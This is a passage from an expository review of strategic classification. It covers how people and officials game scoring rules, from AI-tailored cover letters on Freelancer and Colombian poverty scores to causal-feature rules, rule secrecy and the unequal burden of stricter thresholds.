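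A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job, using nine questions such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. The average was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 from late March 2024 onwards. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. Before ChatGPT, letters scored higher when people spent longer on them, but among letters written with the tool, those that took people the longest scored lowest.

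Employers gave less weight to tailored application letters after ChatGPT's release. Before then, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised an applicant's chance of being hired by as much as a $26 price cut. In 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as a $15 price cut.

Galdin and Silbert also checked whether the letters predicted which hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among 8,185 people hired before ChatGPT, each extra point for tailoring went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of doing so. Among 1,659 people hired in the later period, the tailoring score did not predict the rating. The later sample is smaller, but its margin of error is only about half a percentage point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The time a person spent on the application still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before,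 so effort was still a good sign, but employers could no longer see it in the letter.

The ratings are hard to interpret because they exist only for people who got a job. An employer who picks someone with a poor letter probably has another reason to trust them, which weakens the relationship between letters and results in both periods. Some applicants may also have started using language models for the coding work itself, which would change the results independently of the letters.

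Two figures from the same work come from a simulation, not from observation. In a simulated market where letters carry no information, workers in the top fifth for ability get hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Galdin and Silbert built the simulation from data that predate ChatGPT, to separate the effect of losing the information in letters from anything else language models might have changed.

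Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examine the site's own tool more closely in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Only people on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in their letters with changes in other people's. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.3. Tailoring rose most among people who had tailored their letters least before, which made good and bad letter writers harder to tell apart.

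The relationship between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, starting in the first month. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch discounted the letters more than other employers did. The relationship weakened by 70 percent for people who had used the tool and by 36 percent for those who hadn't. Tailoring a letter therefore helped even applicants who wrote every letter by hand less than before, because employers couldn't be sure which letters applicants had written themselves.

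It is much less clear that the tool helped its users. Cui and colleagues estimate that access raised the chance of a reply by about 5 percent, but this result does not hold if the two groups would have followed even slightly different trends without access. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports similar findings from two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants received no more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

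Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed, though they looked at only the first five months. Over Galdin and Silbert's longer period, the completion rate was 99 percent of its earlier level. Completion may have held up partly because employers could also consider an applicant's reputation on the site, which depends on reviews of past work. The relationship between reputation and replies grew 22 percent stronger. Reviews are harder to fake than letters, but newcomers don't have any.

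Here the decision rule was the judgement of thousands of employers, who changed it within weeks. A program that scored letters with fixed weights would have kept giving tailored letters high scores until someone refitted it. The Freelancer studies show how quickly a feature can lose its predictive value once it becomes easy to produce, but they probably understate the harm to an institution that is slow to notice.

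### When officials change the score

Sometimes the features are changed by someone other than the person being scored. Health insurers can add diagnoses to Medicare patients' records, schools can drill pupils for a particular test, and local officials in Colombia could alter how poor a family looked.

In the early 1990s the Colombian government began to direct its social spending at poor households. In a Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, it surveyed families about things like the condition of their homes and computed a poverty score from their answers. Families with low enough scores qualified for benefits including health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how the scores were distributed around the cut-off.

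When local officials received the formula for the score, a sharp jump appeared in the number of families exactly at the cutoff for eligibility. If nobody interferes, that number should change gradually from one score to the next. The jump was larger in places where elections for mayor were more competitive. In an earlier version of the study, Camacho and Conover also report that more census interviews took place around local elections, and that some households had lower scores than they should have had. Local politicians apparently used the benefits to win votes.

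A jump at a cut-off does not by itself prove that anyone gamed the rule. In the hiring model, applicants who really train also stop once they reach the threshold, so they would cluster there too. The case for manipulation in Colombia is that thousands of families would not suddenly become just poor enough to qualify in the period when officials learned the formula. This is convincing, but it is an inference from the scores. Finding out how many of these families were too well off to qualify would require a second, independent measurement of their living conditions.

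Björkegren and colleagues cite Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. They also quote Camacho and Conover's anecdotes about families who hid their belongings, or who borrowed and lent children. Björkegren and colleagues describe another study, from 2018, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

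### Changed features and measured outcomes

Studies of gaming differ widely in what they measure. The table sorts the main cases by how much the researchers know about the outcome.

| Case | What changed | What is known about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about credit scores (Homonoff and colleagues) | Scores rose | Late payments fell |
| Credit-builder loans (Burke and colleagues) | No average change in scores | Some borrowers fell behind on other loans |
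| Inherited credit histories (Money) | First scores rose by 22 to 42 points | More serious delinquency than among others with the same score |
| Cover letters (Galdin and Silbert) | Letters became better tailored | Tailoring stopped predicting five-star work among those hired |
| Access to an AI letter writer (Cui and colleagues) | Letters became better tailored | No change found in the share of jobs completed |
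| Phone use in Kenya (Björkegren and colleagues) | Phone use, in response to payments | Assumed fixed, since phone use could hardly affect it |
| Poverty scores in Colombia (Camacho and Conover) | Scores piled up at the cut-off | Inferred from timing and circumstances |
| Bought credit histories (Avery and colleagues) | Simulated scores rose | Not measured for buyers |

There is strong evidence that people and officials respond to rules, which can be shown from changed features alone. Showing that a score can become less informative requires measured outcomes, and the evidence for this comes mainly from the inherited credit histories and the cover letters. The best support for the stronger claim, that a person's score rose while their own outcome did not change, comes from Kenya, where it follows from the choice of outcomes.

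None of these studies gave a randomly chosen group a better proxy and then measured an outcome such as repayment. The experiment with student-loan borrowers comes closest, since it had random assignment and a real outcome, but the borrowers responded by paying on time. The studies also don't show how common gaming is in general, because researchers have mostly looked where they had reason to expect it.

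## Would using only causal features solve the problem?

If people game a rule by changing its non-causal features, an obvious remedy is to drop those features. The hiring firm would then score applicants on training alone. Applicants would gain nothing by using a commit generator, and as long as the firm checks degrees with the university, they could raise their scores only by training.

In the hiring model, a unit of training raises the score by one point under either rule, so using fewer features doesn't give people less reason to improve. But the causal rule predicts skill less well.

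### What dropping the proxy costs

Before anyone adapts, dropping GitHub activity raises the mean squared error of the firm's predictions from 0.5 to 1. The firm then turns away good self-taught programmers and interviews some graduates who learned little.

Now suppose every applicant installs a generator and raises Z by 2. Each score under the old rule rises by 1, skill stays the same, and the error becomes 0.5 + 1² = 1.5. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, prove that errors add up like this for linear rules in general, as long as people's changes are uncorrelated with the features they start with. The total is the rule's error on the original population plus its squared error in predicting what people's changes do to their outcomes. If everyone raises Z by a, that comes to

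0.5 + a²/4

The causal rule's error stays at 1, so it wins only if a is greater than about 1.41.

Whether applicants go that far depends on how much effort it takes to generate activity. Suppose each point of score is worth one unit of effort to them, and changing a feature by an amount a takes a²/2 units of effort. If activity is as hard to change as training, they generate only half a unit of activity, and the old rule's error rises from 0.5 to 0.56. The causal rule has the lower error only when generating activity takes less than about a third of the effort of the same amount of training.

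Even this comparison is too favorable to the causal rule, because the firm can adjust the old one. If every score rises by the same amount, the firm can subtract that amount and bring the error back to 0.5, so only differences in how much scores rise do lasting damage. Suppose a random half of the applicants add 4 units of activity and the rest add none. The old rule's error is now 2.5. But if the firm measures the skill of some of these applicants and fits a new linear rule, the weight on activity falls from 1/2 to 1/6 and the error falls to 0.83, which is still better than ignoring activity. Dropping the proxy is best only if it has become nearly worthless, or if even a small weight on it would prompt a large response from applicants.

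The loss of accuracy also varies a lot between real datasets. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) sorted the features in four public datasets into those people can improve, can only manipulate, or cannot change. They compared an ordinary rule with one that leaves out the manipulable features, before and after simulated manipulation. The table gives the percentage of cases each rule got wrong.

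| Prediction | Ordinary rule, no manipulation | Ordinary rule, after manipulation | Manipulable features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 29.5 | 34.7 | 29.7 |
| Income, from census data | 23.1 | 49.2 | 33.6 |
| German loans | 30.9 | 39.3 | 36.1 |
| Spam email | 7.1 | 38.9 | 10.2 |

Leaving out the manipulable features barely reduces performance for credit cards but reduces it by more than ten percentage points for incomes. After manipulation, the rule without those features does better on all four datasets. But the third column is close to a worst case, because in the simulation everyone knows the rule, manipulation is easy, and everyone who can gain acceptance by manipulating does so if it is worth the effort.

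All this assumes that the firm can record the causes. If it had no reliable record of training, a purely causal rule would have no features left. Its error would be 2, compared with 2/3 for a rule that uses only GitHub activity. Applicants would also lose a reason to train, since training builds real skill, which raises their GitHub activity.

### When a causal rule makes no mistakes

Góis and colleagues prove that under some conditions a causal rule makes no errors once people have adapted. To see how, suppose that borrowers whose families would help in an emergency repay if they have at least $100 a month left after expenses, and that borrowers without such families need $300. The lender can see how much a borrower has left each month, but not whether the family would help. Nobody with less than $100 repays, everybody with $300 or more does, and in between only those whose families would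 help repay.

The lender accepts everyone with a surplus of $300 or more. If a loan is worth enough to them, everyone in the middle range raises their surplus to $300 and then repays whether or not their family would help. People who start below $100 either stay there, in which case the lender correctly rejects them, or also reach $300 and repay. The lender makes no mistakes, even if loans become more valuable and people become willing to do more to get one. A rule that gives weight to a proxy can fail when that happens, because people who once found it too much trouble to fake the proxy may now think it worthwhile.

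The proof needs several assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor together determine the outcome, with nothing left to chance.
- The outcome depends continuously on the causal features, through an underlying score, and a change that helps one person never hurts another.
- From anywhere in the ambiguous range, a limited change in the causal features guarantees a good outcome, whatever the hidden factor.
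- People know the rule, the cost of a change is its size, and acceptance is worth enough for everyone in the ambiguous range to leave it.

These conditions are hard to meet. In the hiring model, talent follows a normal distribution, so no amount of training guarantees a particular level of skill, and the ambiguous range never ends. Borrowers also fall ill or lose their jobs after the lender approves them.

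The theorem also guarantees only that *some* causal rule makes no mistakes. A lender that fits a rule to past surpluses would usually put the threshold where repayment becomes more likely than not. If that were $200, some of the people who raised their surplus only that far would default. To find the rule that makes no mistakes, the lender has to know where the ambiguous range ends. That rule also requires some good borrowers to raise their surplus unnecessarily. Someone with a surplus of $150 and a helpful family would have repaid anyway, but has to double their surplus before the lender accepts them.

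When chance also affects the outcome, Góis and colleagues split the error after adaptation into three parts. They measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are.

1. *Incomplete information* is the loss from not seeing the hidden factor, even with the best possible rule for the adapted population.
2. *Transfer error* is the extra loss from using a rule fitted to the old population in place of that best rule.
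3. The remainder is the randomness in outcomes that would be left if the institution could see everything.

A rule that makes the best use of the causal features has no transfer error, because the relationship between those features and the outcome stays the same when people change them. Its loss from incomplete information is also limited by the hidden factor's entropy, a measure of how uncertain that factor is. A rule that uses every feature usually captures more information about the hidden factor, but its transfer error has no upper limit. A cautious institution might therefore prefer the causal rule even if it expects that rule to do slightly worse.

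This guarantee requires that the hidden factor not affect the causal features. In the paper's lending example, the hidden factor is socioeconomic status and the causal feature is income. Status almost certainly affects income too, so the causal rule can overestimate people who raise their income in response to the rule, and it still has transfer error.

Góis and colleagues tested their results on simulated people with one causal feature and one proxy. As acceptance became more valuable, the most accurate rule gave the proxy less and less weight, and eventually none. In another test, they used real data for the observed feature and simulated the rest. The tests show that the mathematics works as described in populations built to fit it, but they can't show how often real applicants resemble those populations.

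### Do causal features work better on real data?

One reason to expect causal rules to hold up is the idea that causes work the same way everywhere, while other correlations vary. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several populations, so they could fit models to some and measure accuracy on another.

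The researchers sorted the features using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes. They called obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They counted high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both on the populations they had learned from and on the new one. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy as these models when they moved to a new population, except in one task where the causal model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks with clear effects of the outcome among the features, adding these effects to the causes improved predictions for the new population.

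This result and that of Góis and colleagues seem opposed because they concern different kinds of change. In Nastl and Hardt's data, nobody was trying to get past a rule. People with diabetes tend to have high blood pressure across populations, so blood pressure remains useful for prediction. Someone who uses a commit generator, by contrast, deliberately breaks the relationship between activity and skill. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings "don't contradict the theory", which gives guarantees for the worst possible change but few for mild ones. In their simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift, just as the causal rule in the hiring model does better only when a is above 1.41.

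The causal models also had very few features. In two hospital tasks they used 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome. Models using the larger "arguably causal" feature sets did better, but never outperformed models using all the features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those whose relationship with the outcome differed most between populations. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features had hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues then simulated data in which the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome reversed, and the causal model did better on those data.

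They suggest that Nastl and Hardt may have mislabelled some features or that unrecorded causes affected the results. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a lender would face the same problems, since it would have to label features with the same kind of knowledge and would also be missing some causes. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore good evidence that a list of plausible causes is not necessarily a stable basis for prediction, though they are weak evidence about gaming.

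An institution that can collect some outcomes after people adapt doesn't have to decide in advance whether to use only causal features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a learner with plenty of old data, a few labelled cases from a new population and several candidate sets of features that might be stable. They prove that, for linear prediction, the number of new cases needed to benefit from the best candidate scales inversely with the gap in error between it and the others. Choosing between two rules whose errors differ by 0.5, as in the hiring model when everyone adds 2 units of activity, takes about one fiftieth as many cases as when they differ by 0.01, so large shifts are the easiest to learn from. But the firm would need to measure the skill of a representative sample of applicants,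 including some it would normally reject.

In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different on different skin tones, while the other may not. If the second symptom is stable across skin tones, it is worth keeping even though it doesn't cause the cancer. The same reasoning applies to gaming. The firm can keep an effect of skill that nobody can fake, perhaps the result of a supervised programming test.

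### Accuracy, improvement and the true causes

An institution might want its rule to predict accurately, lead people to improve, and show how much each feature affects the outcome. Shavit and colleagues show that these aims can require different rules when the institution can't see some of the causes.

One example is a car insurer that wants to predict accident costs. It knows whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. In the example, only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by one unit each.

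- To make customers safer, the insurer should reward **owning a car**. People who buy one drive more defensively to protect it, which cuts their costs by two units. But the discount also goes to existing owners, who are no safer than before, so predictions get worse.
- **Driving a minivan** is useful for prediction, because many minivan drivers are careful parents. Buying one to get a discount makes nobody safer.
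- **The motorcycle licence** is the only recorded feature with a true effect of its own. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless. They gain one unit from the licence and lose two from careless driving, so a discount for it makes them worse drivers overall.

The last case matters most for the proposal to use only causal features. The licence is a cause of lower costs by any ordinary definition, but rewarding it still does harm because the action people take to get it also changes a hidden cause in a way that raises costs. An institution therefore has to know what people do to change a feature, as well as how the feature affects the outcome.

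Shavit and colleagues say that the conflict disappears if the institution can record every cause. A rule with the true weights is then accurate however people respond, because any change in a feature changes the score and the outcome by the same amount. But their formula for the rule that produces the most improvement gives more weight to features that are easier to improve. For example, a school that has a fixed total weight to assign and wants to raise achievement as much as possible should favour the subjects in which pupils can progress quickly. The true weights produce the most improvement only in special cases, such as when every feature is equally easy to change.

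These results apply only to outcomes that are linear in the features, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out. But the conflict arises even in the simple hiring model, where the true weight of training is 1 and the most accurate rule before anyone adapts gives it only 1/2.

### Keeping the proxy and steering effort

Dropping a feature reduces its weight to zero, but a smaller reduction is often enough. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people divide a fixed budget of effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort.

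Suppose a rule never gives someone a worse result for a higher feature value. If it leads people to choose the desired activities, then a simple weighted sum of the features does too, which means the evaluator doesn't need a more complicated rule. There is also an efficient way to compute the weights.

In the classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. Studying is the best use of time when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If cheating and copying added 3.5 points, the test would have to count for between 43 and 57 percent. At 4 points, the test and homework would have to count equally, and above 4 points no weighting would make studying the best use of time.

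By the same calculation, the hiring firm can do better by keeping a small weight on GitHub activity than by dropping it. Suppose again that a unit of training takes 200 hours, a unit of generated activity takes 20, and effort is proportional to the change. If activity has a weight of 0.1 and training a weight of 0.9, one point of score takes 200 hours by either route. With slightly less weight on activity, training is quicker and nobody has a reason to use the generator. The error is then about 0.82, compared with 1 for the purely causal rule. The adjusted rules in the Kenyan phone experiment used a similar idea.

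To choose these weights, the firm must know how much each activity raises each feature and how long the activity takes. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that these amounts and times are the same for everyone. If a few applicants could generate commits in half the time, they would still use the generator at a weight of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues build the adjustment into how they fit the rule. For each person in the data, their method calculates the most that person could profitably raise their score by changing only manipulable features, and the most by changing only improvable ones. It then looks for weights that still classify people correctly after the manipulation and that accept as many people as possible after the improvement. Weight on a manipulable feature makes manipulation more rewarding, so the method keeps that weight only if the feature predicts well enough to justify it.

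After simulated manipulation, this rule got 29.0 percent of the income cases wrong, compared with 33.6 percent for the rule without manipulable features. On the two credit datasets, the differences were within the variation between test runs. On spam, this rule made more errors, at 14.7 percent compared with 10.2 percent. Chen and colleagues also report an improvement rate, which is the share of people with a bad outcome who could get accepted by changing only improvable features. In the German loan data, it was 53 percent under this rule and 34 percent under the rule without manipulable features. But this rate counts acceptances rather than better outcomes, so a lenient rule can raise it without helping anyone improve.

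The method requires a list of which features are improvable and how hard each one is to change. Chen and colleagues treat features with unknown effects as manipulable. When they mislabelled a manipulable feature as improvable in a test on simulated data, the method's error after manipulation rose from 20.6 to 25.3 percent. In that test, a rule that dropped only the other manipulable feature had almost the same error before and after manipulation, which suggests that the simulated people never changed the mislabelled one. Real people would, so the test probably understates the harm from mislabelling.

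Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan, Chen and colleagues find that any weight on a manipulable feature leads to some manipulation. The results differ because Chen and colleagues assume that people save effort by spreading a change over several features, and that improving one feature doesn't raise the others. Under these assumptions, keeping the weight small reduces manipulation but doesn't end it.

An institution can also keep the weights and change the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models manipulation as easier than improvement but usually less effective at raising the score. Suppose cheating adds about 5 points to an exam mark and studying adds about 20. With a pass mark of 60, someone who expects 57 will cheat. With a pass mark of 65, cheating is no longer enough, so they study. Someone who expects 62 may now cheat, but the examiner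 can tolerate this if most people at that level know the material. To find the right threshold, the institution needs to know how difficult both actions are, their likely effects, and how scores are distributed among qualified and unqualified people.

Repeated testing is another way to encourage improvement, because people keep some of what they learn but have to cheat again each time. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model a series of levels that rise in difficulty and reward. Gaming and improvement raise a single score by equal amounts, so no choice of weights can favour improvement. In a one-off test, people choose whichever takes less effort.

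Suppose improving takes three times as much effort as gaming, but people retain 80 percent of their skill from one test to the next. Someone who games must start over for every test, while someone who has learned the material only needs to relearn the 20 percent they forgot, which takes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times as much effort as gaming. Huang and colleagues show how to space the levels so that people who never game do better in the long run than people who never improve. The institution has to know how much effort gaming and improving take and how fast skills fade. People also have to think beyond the next test, or they will still game it. A firm that screens each applicant only once can't use this method.

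The June 2026 model by Shrivastava and colleagues does not require a list of causal and non-causal features. It estimates each record's chance of a good outcome from past data and assumes that people who change their records take on the new record's chance. For example, if someone would have failed with a record that has a 40 percent chance of success, moving to a record with a 60 percent chance gives them a one in three chance of succeeding instead. Under this assumption, the amount of data needed to learn a good linear rule grows only in proportion to the number of features. With just one feature, the best threshold lies between the one set by ignoring people's responses and the stricter one set by assuming that every response is gaming.

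The institution still has to know how hard each change is for people and how much they value acceptance. It also has to assume that past correlations show what a change would do, which amounts to treating every recorded feature as causal. Shrivastava and colleagues also assume that the chance of a good outcome depends on a weighted sum of the features and never falls as that sum rises, and they check this on real datasets. The hiring data would pass such a check, since the chance that an applicant is skilled rises steadily with X + Z. Data from before people adapted therefore can't show that the model's main assumption fails for applicants with a generator.

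## Does keeping the rule secret help, and who pays for guarding against gaming?

People can't deliberately raise a score without some idea of what raises it, so keeping the rule secret is an obvious defence against gaming. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and hides both the formula and the scores so that tax evaders can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Credit bureaus and insurers give similar reasons for their own secrecy. The Kenyan phone experiment offers some support, since ordinary rules predicted less well once participants learned how they worked. But Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that institutions usually overstate the danger of gaming.

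### When disclosure does harm

In their account, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the rule relies on a loose proxy, people can change that proxy without too much expense or effort, and the change leads to a wrong decision. A software firm that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines uses a loose proxy that applicants can change cheaply. If the firm instead uses grades in software engineering courses and checks them with the university, applicants who learn about the rule have a reason to study.

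Some disclosures let people challenge a rule without helping them game it. Suppose an employer prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people are better at reaching the bottom shelves. Similarly, a prisoner who learns that a parole board's rule predicts rearrest, when the board's concern is violent crime, can challenge that choice but can't use the information to game the rule.

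Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complicated rules are hard to game, because people may have to change many features together and need to know how the rule combines them. They therefore suggest that institutions can often publish the outcome they predict, the sources of their data and the list of features, while keeping the weights secret.

This protects a rule less well if one of its features is easy to change and it is obvious which direction helps. An applicant who knows that GitHub activity counts has a reason to install a commit generator, whatever the feature's exact weight. Cofone and Strandburg also expect people to rarely falsify data that comes from a third party. But the companies that sold places on strangers' credit cards changed what lenders reported to the credit bureaus.

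Institutions may have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a biased rule or a poor proxy. An institution that must publish its rule has more reason to look for a proxy that is hard to fake.

### Moves and countermoves

Secrecy is only one of the defences that Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe. They sort gaming into four kinds:

- **Avoidance** means staying out of the rule's reach, as when a smuggler takes a road without checkpoints.
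- **Altered conduct** changes what the institution records. A borrower whose lender tracks their phone might leave it at home when they visit a casino.
- **Altered input** falsifies the record, for example by lying about income on a tax return.
- **Obfuscation** floods the institution with misleading data, often with the help of many other people.

Besides hiding the rule, an institution can collect more data, add features, change the rule often or rely on features that are hard to change, such as employment history or postcode. But collecting more data is more intrusive, and relying on fixed features leaves rejected people with little they can do to improve their chances. Occasionally a defence helps honest people too. When some people put their Fitbits on dogs or machines to collect steps, the industry made its sensors better at recognising human steps, which also reduced accidental overcounting.

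### People who have to guess

People can still try to work out a secret rule by comparing their results with those of friends, reading advice online or pooling their data. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that guesses based on such information can hurt the institution as well as the people guessing.

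In the hiring model, an applicant's honest score is the score they have before changing anything, and the firm wants to interview the 21 percent of applicants whose honest score is at least 1. Applicants can raise their score by one point with 40 hours of work on a commit generator, which is the most work they would do for an interview. The firm therefore raises the threshold to 2. If everyone knows the threshold, 5 percent of applicants pass without doing anything, the 16 percent who start between 1 and 2 use the generator to reach it, and the firm interviews exactly the people it wanted.

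Now suppose the firm keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those who start between 1 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those who start between 1.9 and 2 leave theirs alone because they think they already pass. The firm rejects both groups, and so loses three quarters of the people it wanted. By the usual standards the applicants' guess was excellent, since fewer than 1 percent of them have an honest score between 1.9 and 2. The small error does so much damage because people who respond to a threshold end up with scores right beside it.

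Guessing too high does less harm. If applicants believe the threshold is 2.1, the firm loses only the 2 percent who start just above 1 and decide that an interview isn't worth the effort. Most of the others do up to four hours of unnecessary work.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the rule's error when people have to guess it, minus its error when they know it. This difference can be negative, because secrecy can correct some of the mistakes that the published rule would make. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so the price of opacity is always positive if the share of people whose result changes because of secrecy is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

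They tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another, using the site's risk ratings as the outcome and simulating how borrowers would respond. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had seen only a few other applications and their results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When borrowers had seen very few examples, the lender using a secret rule rejected about half of the qualified borrowers it would have accepted under a published one.

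Secrecy favours people with well-informed friends. The researchers also used Prosper's records of who knew whom to simulate borrowers who learned only from people near them in the network. One borrower would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been refused, so she drew the wrong lesson, changed her features and was refused too.

These results concern a lender that makes its rule stricter, as if everyone knew it, and then hides it, so they don't show that publishing a rule always makes decisions more accurate. If the hiring firm could keep its rule so secret that nobody thought of using a generator, it could leave the threshold at 1 and interview the right people without making anyone do extra work. The argument for secrecy depends on how well the firm can keep its rule secret. A firm that expects to succeed should not also raise the threshold.

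### Qualified people pay for a stricter threshold

Publishing the higher threshold restores the firm's accuracy, but at the applicants' expense. The 16 percent who start between 1 and 2 spend an average of 23 hours faking commits to get interviews that their honest records should already have earned them. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as

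E[lowest cost of reaching acceptance | Y = 1]

where Y = 1 means that the person is qualified. It counts the effort a person would need, even if they decide that acceptance isn't worth it.

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that if outcomes are fixed and looking more qualified takes more effort, an institution can't become more accurate than its ordinary rule without increasing the social burden, which is the effort qualified people must make to be accepted. But it can choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. An aid organisation might do this after a disaster, because the people who most need help may find it hardest to prove their need, but false claims also use up supplies.

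The burden is often unequal. Suppose applicants in group B have the same range of honest scores as group A but need 80 hours to raise their score by one point, perhaps because fewer of them know anyone who has used a generator. Everyone would still spend up to 40 hours to get an interview. In the table, applicants with an honest score of at least 1 count as qualified. Effort is averaged over all qualified applicants, and errors are shares of all applicants in the group.

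| Threshold | Effort needed, group A | Effort needed, group B | Wrongly accepted, group A | Wrongly rejected, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 13% | 0% |
| 1.75 | 10.5 hours | 21 hours | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 17.5 hours | 35 hours | 0% | 10% |

No single threshold is right for both groups. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove a general version of this result in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. When one group finds it harder to change its features, an institution using its best rule wrongly rejects some people from that group and wrongly accepts some from the other. Separate thresholds would solve the problem in this example, but institutions can rarely treat people differently by group, especially if the group is legally protected.

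Helping group B adapt can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the firm most wants to avoid rejecting good applicants, so it starts with a threshold of 1.5. It then pays for help that lets group B use generators as quickly as group A. A threshold of 2 now sorts both groups correctly, so the firm adopts it. In group A, people who start between 0.5 and 1 lose their interviews. In group B, someone who starts at 1.5 now needs 20 hours of effort instead of none, and someone who starts at 1.25 needs 30 hours instead of 20. No applicant in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect, and find that in many such cases everyone, including the institution, would prefer that nobody could change their features.

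A stricter threshold can also widen the gap in burden between groups that need equal effort to raise their scores, if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. For example, an employer may treat grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, but a careful applicant may make them because English is their second language. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold would therefore increase the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The score difference comes from real data, but the researchers had to assume how much effort it takes to raise a score by one point.

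A rule can accept the same share of qualified people from each group and still burden one group more, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out. The qualified people it rejects may be just below the threshold in one group and far below it in the other.

### When stricter rules help the people they score

Milli and colleagues prove their trade-off under the assumption that people can't improve. Góis and colleagues drop this assumption and also count what happens after acceptance, since a borrower who gets a mortgage and then defaults may lose their home. In their model, a person gains utility δ from acceptance, loses some for any change to their features, and loses a further δ₂ if they are accepted but the outcome is bad.

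If δ₂ is zero, people still lose on average when an institution starts to allow for adaptation, because it accepts fewer of them or makes them work harder. But if δ₂ is large enough, they can gain on average. For example, suppose that acceptance is worth 1 and a stricter rule has these effects:

- 20 percent of people improve where they would previously have gamed the rule.
- 10 percent lose an acceptance that would have ended badly.
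- The average person spends an extra 0.1 on effort.

People lose 0.1 through extra effort and 0.1 through fewer acceptances, but 30 percent of them avoid a bad outcome after acceptance. They are better off on average if the harm from such an outcome exceeds 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, which is less than the value of acceptance.

This reply fits mortgages better than job interviews, since an applicant who fakes their way into an interview may lose only an afternoon. It also concerns averages, so some people who were already qualified may simply have to do more. People in the model ignore the later loss when they decide how to respond, so part of their gain comes from being denied loans they wanted but would have failed to repay. Góis and colleagues support the result with a proof and simulations, not with data on how borrowers fared.

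### Is it wrong to game an unjustified rule?

Gaming may correct a wrong rejection, though so far we have counted it as a mistake whenever gaming gets someone accepted. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of job applicants who change their names on applications because a rule learned from biased hiring decisions would mark them down. They also describe a prisoner with an addiction who is likely to be rearrested for drug offences but not to become violent. If the parole board cares only about violence and its rule predicts rearrest, she may get the right decision by lying about her addiction.

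They call this error correction, and accept that people may disagree about the prisoner. One difference is that a name shouldn't affect a hiring decision at all, so changing it hides nothing the employer is entitled to use. But a violent prisoner could tell the same lie about drugs. The commit generator has the same problem, since it helps applicants whose records understate their skill but works just as well for everyone else.

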